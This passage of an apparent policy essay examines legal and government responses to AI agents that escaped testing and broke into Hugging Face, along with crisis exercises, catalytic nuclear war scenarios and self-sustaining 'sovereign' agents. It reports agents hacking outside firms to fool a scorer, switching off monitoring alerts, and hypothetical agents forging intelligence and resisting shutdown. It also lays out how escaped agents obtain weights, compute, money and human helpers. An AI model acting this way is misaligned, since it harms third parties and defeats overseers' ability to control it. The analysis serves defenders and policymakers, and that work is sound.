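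Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal: developers would agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that companies could easily game such a measure. Each company is likely to prefer a limit that suits its own way of building models, which is a good reason to have someone else choose it. Self-interest probably shaped the details of all these proposals, though companies can shape rules in their own favor without acting in bad faith. A chief executive's mixed motives are also not a reason to reject a rule that would bind his own company too.

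### The June order against Anthropic

The US government had shown in June that it could stop an AI company's product at once. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Csernatoni and Pawlak explain that this effectively disabled both models for every customer. The models returned after nineteen days.

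Csernatoni and Pawlak do not report which threat the government gave as its reason, but the design of the order suggests that officials feared foreign spies or criminals would misuse a model. The order sorts users by nationality, which would do little to stop a model that attacks on its own, since such a model is no safer when an American is using it. The timing also suggests that misuse was the concern, because Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April over the model's hacking skills, while the public did not learn of the Hugging Face break-in until July.

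The government seems to have moved faster against possible human misuse than against actual attacks by AI agents. It disabled two models by order in June, but 70 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the voluntary accord. This comparison overstates the difference in concern, because officials could use export controls immediately, as TSA could use its emergency powers after the Colonial Pipeline attack, but had no equivalent power over an agent that escapes from a test. OpenAI had also shut down the research models behind most of the attack by the end of July, so an emergency order would have achieved less. And because the administration was already in conflict with Anthropic over military use, the June order may not show how it would treat a company it was on better terms with.

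Lawfare cites an argument by its senior editor, Alan Rozenshtein, that export controls already work as a "kill switch" for advanced AI, with serious due-process problems. Due process includes a fair chance to contest a government decision. Officials who can disable a product for all its users without explaining why could do so for bad reasons. But they would need to act quickly if an agent were spreading, which suggests that Congress should write an emergency power with a time limit and a prompt hearing afterwards. The Information (2026) reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models.

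### Hacking law and the missing human intent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or, for some offences, intentionally. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, observes that the law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a federal appeals court ruling that an AI agent cannot itself violate the law, although the person using it might.

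The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) shows how cases become harder to prove as the human's part shrinks. If someone tells an agent to break into a company, the agent is a tool and the case is fairly ordinary. If someone gives a capable agent a vague task and it breaks in to complete it, a court might ask whether the user should have foreseen this. The hardest cases to prove are those in which neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have expected what the agent did. Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, the doctrine that people who deliberately avoid learning of a crime can be treated as knowing about it.

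OpenAI's conduct falls between the last two of these cases. Alston & Bird's lawyers write that ignored warnings and disabled safety controls could change the analysis, and OpenAI kept its test running after the June alert with the hacking filters off. But its staff apparently failed to understand the alert, which is different from deliberately avoiding finding out. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to test without the filters. A criminal case would probably depend on internal messages showing that someone expected the agents to attack outside companies and chose not to check.

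In June a White House executive order told the Justice Department to prioritize enforcing hacking laws against AI-enabled intrusions and the activity of autonomous agents, though it could not expand those laws. By mid-October nobody had filed criminal charges over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would extend the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to "AI agent operators". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a wider debate over whether to use that law, the powers of the Federal Trade Commission or new legislation.

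A company is easier to hold accountable under civil law, because it can be negligent without intending harm. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, who compares a developer to a tiger's owner. The owner did not mean the tiger to hurt anyone but is responsible for leaving its cage unlocked.

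American judges sometimes define negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party that skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that pausing a test for a week costs a developer $2 million, and that continuing carries a 5 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost others $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the developer should pause. The payroll company in the earlier example failed the same test because it counted only its own losses, and negligence law is meant to make companies count other people's losses too.

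The dispute is usually over what the company should have known about *P*. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that plaintiffs would have to show a failure to take precautions against foreseeable harm, which becomes easier as such incidents become more common. The way a company describes an incident therefore matters. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", and Lawfare noted that the company's first account did not present it as negligence or as a badly configured test environment. It is easier to excuse a company for failing to foresee something that has never happened before, but each new case weakens that excuse for OpenAI and its competitors.

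Product liability, which holds makers responsible for defective products, fits this case less well because it normally covers products sold or supplied to others, and OpenAI was testing its research model internally. It would suit a case like that of the assistant that hacked a booking system to get its user into a fitness class. The SAFE AI Act could avoid this distinction by making developers directly liable for unintended actions by their AI systems.

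LASST is trying another route with its suit of 29 September, which accuses OpenAI of breaking California's own computer-crime law. The suit relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Even without that defence available to OpenAI, LASST has to show that the company "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused someone to access them, which again raises the question of what people at OpenAI knew. LASST also has to show an injury of its own, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the attack. Hugging Face would have found it far easier to prove injury. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

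### What California has to show

Under the AI laws of Illinois, New York and California, a developer's duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review. These are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. The investigation concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the break-ins. A regulator who wants to know about smaller incidents, which may be warnings of larger ones, has to use powers under other laws or go to court.

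California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November, relying on two much older kinds of law. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face.

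To win on nuisance, Bonta must show that OpenAI's testing endangers the public at large, since California's civil code defines a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. This may be his hardest task. The break-in harmed one company directly, and there are no reports that it hurt anyone or cut off an essential service. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* therefore emphasises the risk to every computer connected to the internet, along with OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret, because an agent that opened a forbidden file and one that entered a foreign health database might each count as one loss of control. Bonta says OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would clarify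 what the number covers.

He also has to connect the danger to the company's choices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June is useful evidence for him. The company can answer that its staff had closed the flaw before resuming the tests and believed the repair was enough.

Bonta's fraud claim alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while disregarding its own policies. To prove it, he will need particular statements that were likely to mislead the public when OpenAI made them. A claim of constant oversight could be strong evidence if the records show that nobody was watching, but a general promise to take safety seriously would be weak evidence.

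A court is more likely to order changes if the danger continues. OpenAI will point to the safeguards it has added since July. Bonta can point to OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Those profits could be hard to calculate, because OpenAI does not sell its tests, but they help it build the models it sells.

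An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had break-ins of their own, which may be a reason to investigate them too, but a company usually can't excuse harm it caused by pointing to others that caused similar harm. OpenAI's objection is a better argument for legislation, which would set the same duties for every developer in advance, than for dismissing the case.

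Bonta also makes the economic argument about externalities in his complaint. He writes that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. If he wins, developers will have a financial reason to consider those costs before they run a test. However, a court may take years to decide, and the models that caused the dispute will be long out of date by then.

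### What the public would support

The political response depends partly on what voters want, and the evidence on that is poor. No poll published since July appears to compare how people would respond to the same attack by human hackers and by an AI agent. General surveys about AI are no substitute, because a person may distrust AI companies and still be angrier at a foreign hacking gang.

The behaviour of elected officials is indirect evidence of what voters think. Attorneys general from conservative and liberal states demanded action within about two months of each other, and Hawley and Murphy agree on little else. They evidently did not expect voters to punish them for confronting OpenAI. But asking a company to preserve documents takes nothing away from voters. Officials have not yet had to defend a measure that removes something people use, and the June order lasted less than three weeks.

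Researchers could adapt Shandler and colleagues' experiment on cyberterrorism. Every news report would describe the same hospital shutdown, but the attacker would be a foreign gang, a foreign government, or an AI agent that had escaped from an American developer. Besides measuring anger, the researchers should ask whether participants would accept losing their own AI assistant for a month while investigators worked, and whether they would still accept it if a rival country kept its models running. Another group could read that the attacker was still unknown, since officials in a real crisis may have to choose a response before they find out who was responsible.

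## RAND's crisis exercise: one cyberattack with several possible authors

In spring 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, began studying what senior officials would do about a deadly cyberattack before they knew who was behind it. In its "Robot Insurgency" exercise, fifty people in four groups played the president's security advisers. They wanted to prepare for a conflict with China if China had attacked, and to work closely with China if the attacker was an AI agent that nobody controlled, but they thought it would be very hard to do both.

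### Two meetings, a week apart

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over about two months. Each lasted two hours and simulated a meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. Participants represented the interests of their assigned posts but did not have to imitate anyone who had held them. RAND set the story in the near future and told participants to assume that technology and world politics had barely changed.

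At the first meeting, participants learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

The second meeting is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. Nobody controls them or knows their goals, and they do not communicate.

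The participants included seven current or former senior principals and ten current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, 15 of them junior. RAND invited officials from the intelligence agencies and the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce. It lists no participants from AI developers, robot makers or power companies, so the exercise left out the people who would have the strongest reasons to resist a shutdown and know best how to carry one out.

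### Why the responses were incompatible

All four groups discussed who was most likely to have carried out the attack, because their advice to the president depended on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
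| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Suppose the president decides that China is responsible. American ships and aircraft move towards Taiwan, and Chinese commanders prepare to meet them. A week later, investigators discover that AI agents caused the deaths. The United States needs Chinese companies to isolate data centres and report which machines the agents have reached. But those reports would also show the United States where China's networks are weak, after China has spent a week preparing for an American attack. The opposite mistake could be worse. If Washington blamed AI agents for a Chinese attack and invited Chinese investigators into American networks, it would help the attacker and lose time to protect Taiwan.

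A government might therefore prepare to fight on fairly weak evidence. Suppose the right response leaves a loss of 20, in arbitrary units, whoever the attacker is. Preparing to fight an innocent China leads to a loss of 60, and cooperating with a guilty one leads to a loss of 100. If officials see a 40 per cent chance that China did it and a 60 per cent chance that an AI agent did, preparing to fight has an expected loss of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44. Cooperating has an expected loss of 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52. The government therefore prepares to fight China even though it thinks an AI agent is more likely to be the attacker. If it could learn for certain who the attacker was by waiting, the expected loss would fall to 20, so it should wait as long as the delay adds less than 24 to the loss.

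The participants also gave high priority to faster attribution. But waiting for it is riskier if another attack is coming. In every run, participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures.

They may have overstated the conflict between the two responses. Nobody played China, so the exercise didn't test whether a Chinese government would refuse to help. Washington and Moscow calmed crises during the Cold War while their forces stood ready to fight. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes this partly to communication channels built up over decades, and to leaders having hours rather than seconds to decide. All four of RAND's groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI set up before any crisis. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 could carry a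 warning or a denial, but two militaries on alert would still hesitate to share details of their networks.

RAND's script also made attribution easier than it may be in practice, by giving participants a confirmed answer after a week. OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents' work at Hugging Face, even though it had their records. Investigators would need longer if the agents came from a foreign laboratory or ran on a model that anyone can download. Besides whether the attacker was software, participants wanted to know who owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, since a state could release an agent deliberately and then deny responsibility.

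### Acting before the attacker is known

Participants also looked for no-regret measures, which are worth taking whoever turns out to be responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures can still do harm. Isolating a data centre, for example, would cut a hospital off from any patient records it keeps there. Participants recognised that their emergency measures would have large economic and social effects, and asked for estimates of those effects, but nobody could provide them.

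Participants were also unsure whether the government could carry out a shutdown. Colonial Pipeline closed its whole system in about fifteen minutes because one company owned and controlled it. A government facing compromised robots would have to deal with thousands of owners and many manufacturers. Participants did not know which machines were most vulnerable or how to turn off only those. Many of the machines might be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help. If some of those manufacturers were Chinese, preparing for war with China would make it harder to shut down machines in American cities.

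Some participants proposed building a physical switch into each machine, since an attacker who controls the software could disable a software switch. Two groups discussed the security and civil rights problems of installing switches in so many products. A switch that lets officials stop every self-driving car would be a valuable target for hackers, and a government could use it against people it disliked.

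Participants wanted the government to be able to study an AI model quickly, work out where it came from and find ways to counter it. Many pointed out that most of the experts work for private companies and suggested partnerships with AI laboratories. Such a partnership would be awkward if the laboratory had built the agents.

Later exercises put officials in almost that position. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' own government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. To act against the company, the ministers have to admit a failure of oversight and damage a strategic asset, while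 relying on the developer's own account of the model's risks. In the second half, a rival model with freely available weights and few safeguards appears, so pressure on the first developer no longer helps much.

The Europeans knew that criminals were behind the attacks, so they did not have to choose between fighting and cooperating with another state. Instead, they debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as one. They still named several of the same needs as the Americans, including independent technical expertise, better protection for infrastructure and international arrangements that work quickly. Participants identified these needs whether the attackers were criminals or AI agents, which makes them good candidates for early spending.

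The American groups also found gaps that matter most if the attacker is an AI agent. They had no reliable way to strike back at the agents, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. RAND has examined such countermeasures separately. Participants also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, because the agents might have compromised the existing ones beyond repair. They asked for rules on when and how to use force against an opponent that exists mainly as software, and for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

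Participants also asked for a psychological analysis of the agents, to help the government work out what they wanted and how to communicate with them. Few officials would have guessed that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer, so a government would do better to secure the developer's records than to guess at motives from outside.

### Whether civilians should disable the machines

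The Colonial attack left ordinary people with little to do except save fuel. If AI agents controlled robots and vehicles in homes and workplaces, civilians could affect the outcome directly. Two of RAND's four groups discussed what to ask of civilians. Some participants favoured something like civil defence, in which people might even destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others warned that vigilantes could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis and make the damage worse. They did not agree, though both groups wanted a plan for communicating with the public.

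Civilians can act faster and in more places than any government. Someone standing next to a delivery robot can remove its battery before an official finds out who made it. Some people would act without being asked, and official advice could at least steer them away from the most harmful choices.

Civilians usually cannot tell which machines an attacker has compromised. A water pump's controller looks the same whether or not it has been hacked, and a person who smashes it may leave a neighbourhood without water. People who mean well or are frightened can make a crisis worse, as drivers did when they queued for petrol and hoarded it after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

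A government could avoid part of this dispute by asking people to switch off machines they own and leave everything else to its operators. Switching off a household robot is easy to reverse, unlike destroying a pump. The advice would need exceptions, such as for people who depend on a powered wheelchair or a medical device. Shamir and colleagues found that officials in the European exercises preferred giving specific, practical information to the people most at risk over broad warnings or silence.

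Getting the advice to people may be the harder problem. One of the American groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network. An agent that could send text messages in the government's name could tell people to keep the dangerous machines running and destroy the safe ones. Any plan to enlist civilians therefore needs a trusted way to reach them without that network, and the government would have to explain it to them before the attack.

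### How much four runs can establish

Smith and colleagues use exercises to explore problems that nobody understands well yet, and a few runs can be enough for that. If experienced officials ask for a list of infrastructure to disconnect and nobody can produce one, a single meeting has exposed a gap in planning.

Four runs are poor evidence of how often real governments would choose one response over another. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a pandemic scenario with 119 participants, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations. The four groups also differed a lot. Nine of the twelve people in the third run were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth had worked in government. RAND changed the scenario and the options slightly between runs, so a difference between two groups could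 have come from the people, the changes or chance. Its analysts identified the main issues from written notes, which takes more judgement than counting votes.

RAND's team chose to emphasise loss of control, so the script assumed the most disputed part of the threat, that AI agents could spread worldwide and take over factories. The exercise is therefore no evidence that they could. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, largely because the script had let the agents spread so far. AI agents have since broken into real companies, which makes the first meeting more realistic than it was in 2025, but those agents did not seize factories, and their developer was able to shut them down.

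The exercise also did not measure how the public would behave. Participants worried about panic and vigilantes, but they were guessing.

RAND plans to run the scenario again with groups that can attribute the attack quickly or have better protected infrastructure. This could show which improvement changes decisions more, if the groups are similar and the rest of the script stays the same.

Exercises can also shape what officials expect. On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, members of two House committees took part in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a game set during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 recorded Chinese cyber operations played China. To delay American forces, it attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and then targeted the software that schedules cargo. The game is a useful test of defences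 against China, whose hackers have been preparing for such attacks. But an official who has practised only this scenario may suspect China as soon as a port stops working, even if the cause is an AI agent that broke into the port's computers on its own.

### Could an AI agent set off a nuclear war?

In RAND's scenario, the agents risk causing a war between the United States and China without any known intent. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, the nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) argues that an AI agent might also set two nuclear powers against each other on purpose. Strategists call a war that a third party provokes in this way "catalytic".

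During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small nuclear power would draw the United States and the Soviet Union into war, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*. This never happened, and Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that many considered the idea unworkable. He argues that digital technology has made it more plausible. Hackers without nuclear weapons could attack two rival states at once and lead each to blame the other.

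Johnson's third parties are people and states. Panda replaces them with a self-sustaining agent, an AI system that pays for its own compute and runs without human help. In one of his examples, the agent poses online as an independent expert on one country's missiles. Its reports are accurate, so journalists cite it and the rival country's intelligence analysts come to trust it. During a crisis, it publishes false evidence that the first country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base. The rival concludes that it would have less warning of an attack and puts its forces on higher alert. The first country sees this and may raise its own alert level.

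Panda also imagines an agent paying militias to start violence on a disputed border, or forging messages between governments, neither of which requires access to nuclear weapons. An agent might want such a crisis if the two countries' efforts to regulate AI threatened the computers it ran on. An agent could also cause a crisis by accident, for example by breaking into a sensitive military system for some other purpose.

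The argument assumes that a self-sustaining agent exists, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement compute, as Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out. Panda accepts that a reasonably well-aligned agent should not deliberately cause a nuclear war, so the version in which an agent does this also assumes that its training failed to prevent it. The false expert can succeed only if the intelligence agencies' own AI tools fail to expose it, an assumption Panda acknowledges.

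An agent that wanted to keep running would also have a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, which could destroy the data centres and power stations it depends on. It might still want a crisis short of war, but it could not control how far the crisis escalated. The accidental version is more plausible because it doesn't require the agent to want a conflict.

False information has already caused alarm between governments. In 2016 a website invented an Israeli nuclear threat against Pakistan, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that his country also had nuclear weapons. The exchange ended after Israel's defence ministry said the report was false.

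A more serious case occurred in 2026. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials found the error and called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence "almost started a war". Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) stresses that a human analyst was using the chatbot, so no AI agent was acting on its own.

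The incident supports Panda's view that a false report can bring a nuclear power close to using force against another. It also shows that ordinary checks can catch the error, though here the Americans had time to make them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says AI-generated disinformation is somewhat likely to make crises harder to calm, but that AI could also improve early warning and communication.

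Even a correct attribution might not end the danger because, as Panda points out, a government under attack may detect the agent and still believe that its enemy controls it. Suppose an agent from an American laboratory shut down power stations in China. The American government would have to persuade the Chinese government that the agent had acted without American orders. The best evidence would be the agent's weights and the records of its reasoning, but the laboratory would want to protect its trade secrets and the American government would not want China to have the model.

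## Agents that pay for and copy themselves: what they need and who can deny it

Panda's nuclear scenario assumes a self-sustaining agent, and nobody has confirmed that one exists. Such an agent would have no owner able to stop it, whereas OpenAI could switch off the agents at Hugging Face. It would still need servers, payment systems and help from people. Those who provide these could refuse, although some would lose money by refusing and others would not know that their customer was an AI agent.

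### Three accounts of the threat

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), the evaluator METR examined whether AI agents could earn money, rent compute and multiply outside anyone's control. METR found no decisive barrier, though the models of the time were not capable enough.

CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, from autumn 2026, calls such agents a pathway to irreversible loss of control. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written summary, CNAS calls an agent "persistent" if it runs outside human control but still pursues a fixed goal, and "sovereign" if it pursues its own survival indefinitely. An agent that escapes while trying to earn $10,000 might stop once it has the money, but a sovereign agent would have no reason to stop. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) identifies this refusal to stop as the new risk in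 CNAS's argument.

CNAS lists seven capabilities that define an agent's sovereignty. An agent has minimal sovereignty if it can keep its own model and computers running and can change its own directives. Expanded sovereignty adds the abilities to acquire resources, multiply across many machines, coordinate the copies, resist shutdown and improve itself. Hermes, an agent that runs on a private individual's server, assessed itself against the list. It said it could change its directives, because it had recently edited its own job description, but that it failed the hosting test because a person pays for the electricity. Hermes was joking, but the example shows that an agent can meet half of the minimal definition trivially. Self-hosting is much harder, and outsiders can do more to prevent it.

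"If sovereign agents are not already possible, they will be soon," CNAS warns. Its evidence includes the break-ins of summer 2026 and reported escapes at two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba. Those agents were pursuing narrow tasks, and CNAS treats the cases as warning shots. The cases are good evidence that agents can get out of a test environment, but much weaker evidence that an agent could then find its own computers to run on, since the agents at Hugging Face never had to.

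*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Ee, Rosen and colleagues, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) starts from hacking ability instead. It describes agents that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group, without continuous human oversight. Such an agent would also need operational skills, because it would have to set up computers, pay for them and coordinate its copies. The report suggests that such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030.

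That estimate extrapolates two trends. The length of software tasks that AI can complete had doubled about every seven months, and the equivalent measure for hacking about every eight. At those rates, AI could complete tasks eight to eleven times as long after two years. Ee and colleagues acknowledge that the trends may not continue and that the tests may not resemble the real work. Agents seem to have acquired the hacking skills first. The agents at Hugging Face ran a large break-in together for days, but nobody has yet seen an agent pay for its own computers over a long period.

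Bollinger and colleagues' June 2026 threat profile takes the investigator's point of view. In the escape they imagine, nearly everything the agent uses leaves records with someone else. Their approach fits well with the other two reports. A government may never find out whether an agent is "persistent" or "sovereign", but both kinds have to run on someone's computers.

### How an agent could end up on its own

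*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking out of a test environment from a full escape, after which the agent no longer depends on its developer. Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that breakouts had happened but that full escape was still hypothetical. Hyperdimensional points out that an escape could also begin with a finished product. An assistant that a company uses every day may have payment details and cloud accounts that a model in a test lacks.

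People could also release an agent on purpose. Hyperdimensional describes people its author has met, some well resourced, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents, either as performance art or out of conviction. They would not need to steal anything if they used a model with freely downloadable weights. They could also spare the agent the hardest part of starting up by paying the first bills and opening the first accounts.

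CNAS wants Congress to make people who release such agents liable for the harm that follows. Hermes considers this CNAS's best recommendation, arguing that seat belts worked once carmakers became accountable for their cars. The comparison is fair for an AI company, which has assets to lose and can take precautions, but less convincing for an artist or zealot who has little money and wants the agent to spread. The agent would keep running even if police arrested that person.

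Governments might lose control of agents they built themselves. In March 2026 the White House published a cyber strategy that promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI", as Just Security reports, and other states have similar incentives. Ee and colleagues see a particular danger in secret operations. If the operators supply an agent's servers and restart it after failures, they leave evidence of who they are, so a state that wants to deny involvement has a reason to let the agent find its own servers. But the state can't stop the agent by withholding something the agent can obtain for itself.

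Ee and colleagues do not expect this with early versions, which would have to keep running and stick to their own objectives while several parties tried to shut them down. However, hacking tools have often spread further than their makers expected. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet within a day. A government that lost control of an agent today would also have a strong reason to keep quiet, since asking other countries for help would mean admitting to the operation.

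### What it needs and who could refuse

| What the agent needs | Who could refuse it | Where refusal may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, or access to someone else's model | The developer or the company selling access | Anyone can download the weights of some models |
| Compute | Cloud companies and the owners of hijacked machines | Some hosts do not check their customers or do not care |
| Money | Customers, banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers | No company can freeze some cryptocurrencies |
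| Accounts | Any company that requires proof of identity | A person may open the account |
| Human helpers | The helpers, hiring platforms and the police | Helpers may not know whom they are working for |

A developer has its best chance of stopping an escape before the weights leave its network. It can limit how much data leaves each day. If the weights take up one terabyte and the limit is ten gigabytes a day, copying them out would take 100 days, which gives staff time to notice. The limit also hinders researchers who have good reasons to move large files, so the developer bears the inconvenience of a precaution that mostly protects others. Once a copy is outside, or if the weights were public from the start, the developer cannot withhold them.

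If the agent buys access to commercial models instead, one company's refusal may not be enough to stop it. Hyperdimensional describes swarms that combine models from several developers and rent from dozens of cloud companies. If one company cut off such a swarm, it might switch to a competitor. The companies would have to share information about suspicious customers quickly, which competitors are usually reluctant to do.

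How an agent gets its compute affects who wants to stop it. The owners of hijacked computers will want the agent gone once they find it, but a cloud company earns money from an agent that rents computers and pays on time. If a model needs eight data-centre chips at $2.50 an hour each, for example, the company loses $480 a day by closing the account, while any harm the agent does falls mostly on others. The company is in the same position as the payroll firm that would not pay for better security. CNAS's liability proposal would not change this, because it covers those who release an agent and not those who rent computers to it.

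Some hosts may be unable to refuse an agent. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026), which shares its main title with the CNAS report but is a separate paper, examines agents on decentralised infrastructure. Such an agent can hold money under its own cryptographic keys and run on a network that no single company manages. Hu and Rong argue that this infrastructure makes the agent hard to override. There may be no operator whom a court could order to stop it. But a large model still needs fast chips in a building that has a power supply and an owner. An agent's money may therefore be much harder to reach than the computers it runs on.

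Denying an agent money can be very effective if its profits are thin. Suppose each copy in the example earns $528 a day. One hundred copies then earn $52,800, which is enough to run 110 copies the next day. If payment companies and customers block a tenth of that income, the remaining $47,520 is enough for only 99 copies. The population shrinks even though nobody has found any of its servers. Savings would delay the effect, and stolen compute would weaken it.

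*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a project page about AI systems that support themselves, warns that an agent may gradually turn to illegal work if that pays better. A freelancing website that bans unidentified AI agents therefore makes crime relatively more profitable for them. The ban may still be worthwhile, because crimes have victims who will report the agent, unlike the satisfied customers of an agent that writes advertising copy.

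Banks and many other companies must check their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". Ee and colleagues recommend strengthening these checks to deal with AI agents, particularly those that might buy compute. The checks may already help. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032*, wrote in September that no leading model could yet copy itself from start to finish, mainly because of identity checks and the difficulty of keeping a copy running. Because identity checks are rules, better models will not necessarily overcome them, but companies could relax them to win customers. Hetzscholdt recommends keeping weights, passwords, money, compute and network access under separate controls, so that defenders can withdraw any one of them even if they have lost control of the rest.

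### The people an AI agent might hire

A human helper could pass an identity check, sign a lease or repair a server for an agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that AI agents can already hire people for physical tasks through platforms such as RentaHuman, and suggests that agents might one day become large employers. Some helpers would know they were working for an AI agent and do it out of sympathy or for the wages. Many might assume they had an ordinary remote job, because people often work for companies whose managers they never meet.

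Relying on people makes an agent more vulnerable. Police can arrest a man who knowingly rents a warehouse for it, and he may tell them where the servers are in return for a lighter sentence. Most of the measures governments used after the Colonial Pipeline and Binance attacks work on helpers too. These measures are also useful against an agent that people released on purpose, since those people are probably its first helpers.

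Threats are much less useful against helpers who do not know they are working for an escaped AI system, and may even discourage them from coming forward. Someone who finds out may fear prosecution for the work she has already done. A government could promise that people who report such an employer promptly will not be prosecuted and can keep their wages. That would cost little, as would Segal's similar suggestion for employees who fall for fake job interviews. Hiring platforms could also require every customer to name a legally responsible person, though this would inconvenience small businesses and lose the platforms some trade.

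### How many owners have to cooperate

Suppose defenders try to remove the copies directly. Each day, each copy makes an average of *b* new copies, and defenders then remove a fraction *d* of the total. The population is multiplied each day by (1 + *b*)(1 − *d*), so it shrinks only if that product is less than 1, which requires *d* > *b* / (1 + *b*). The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

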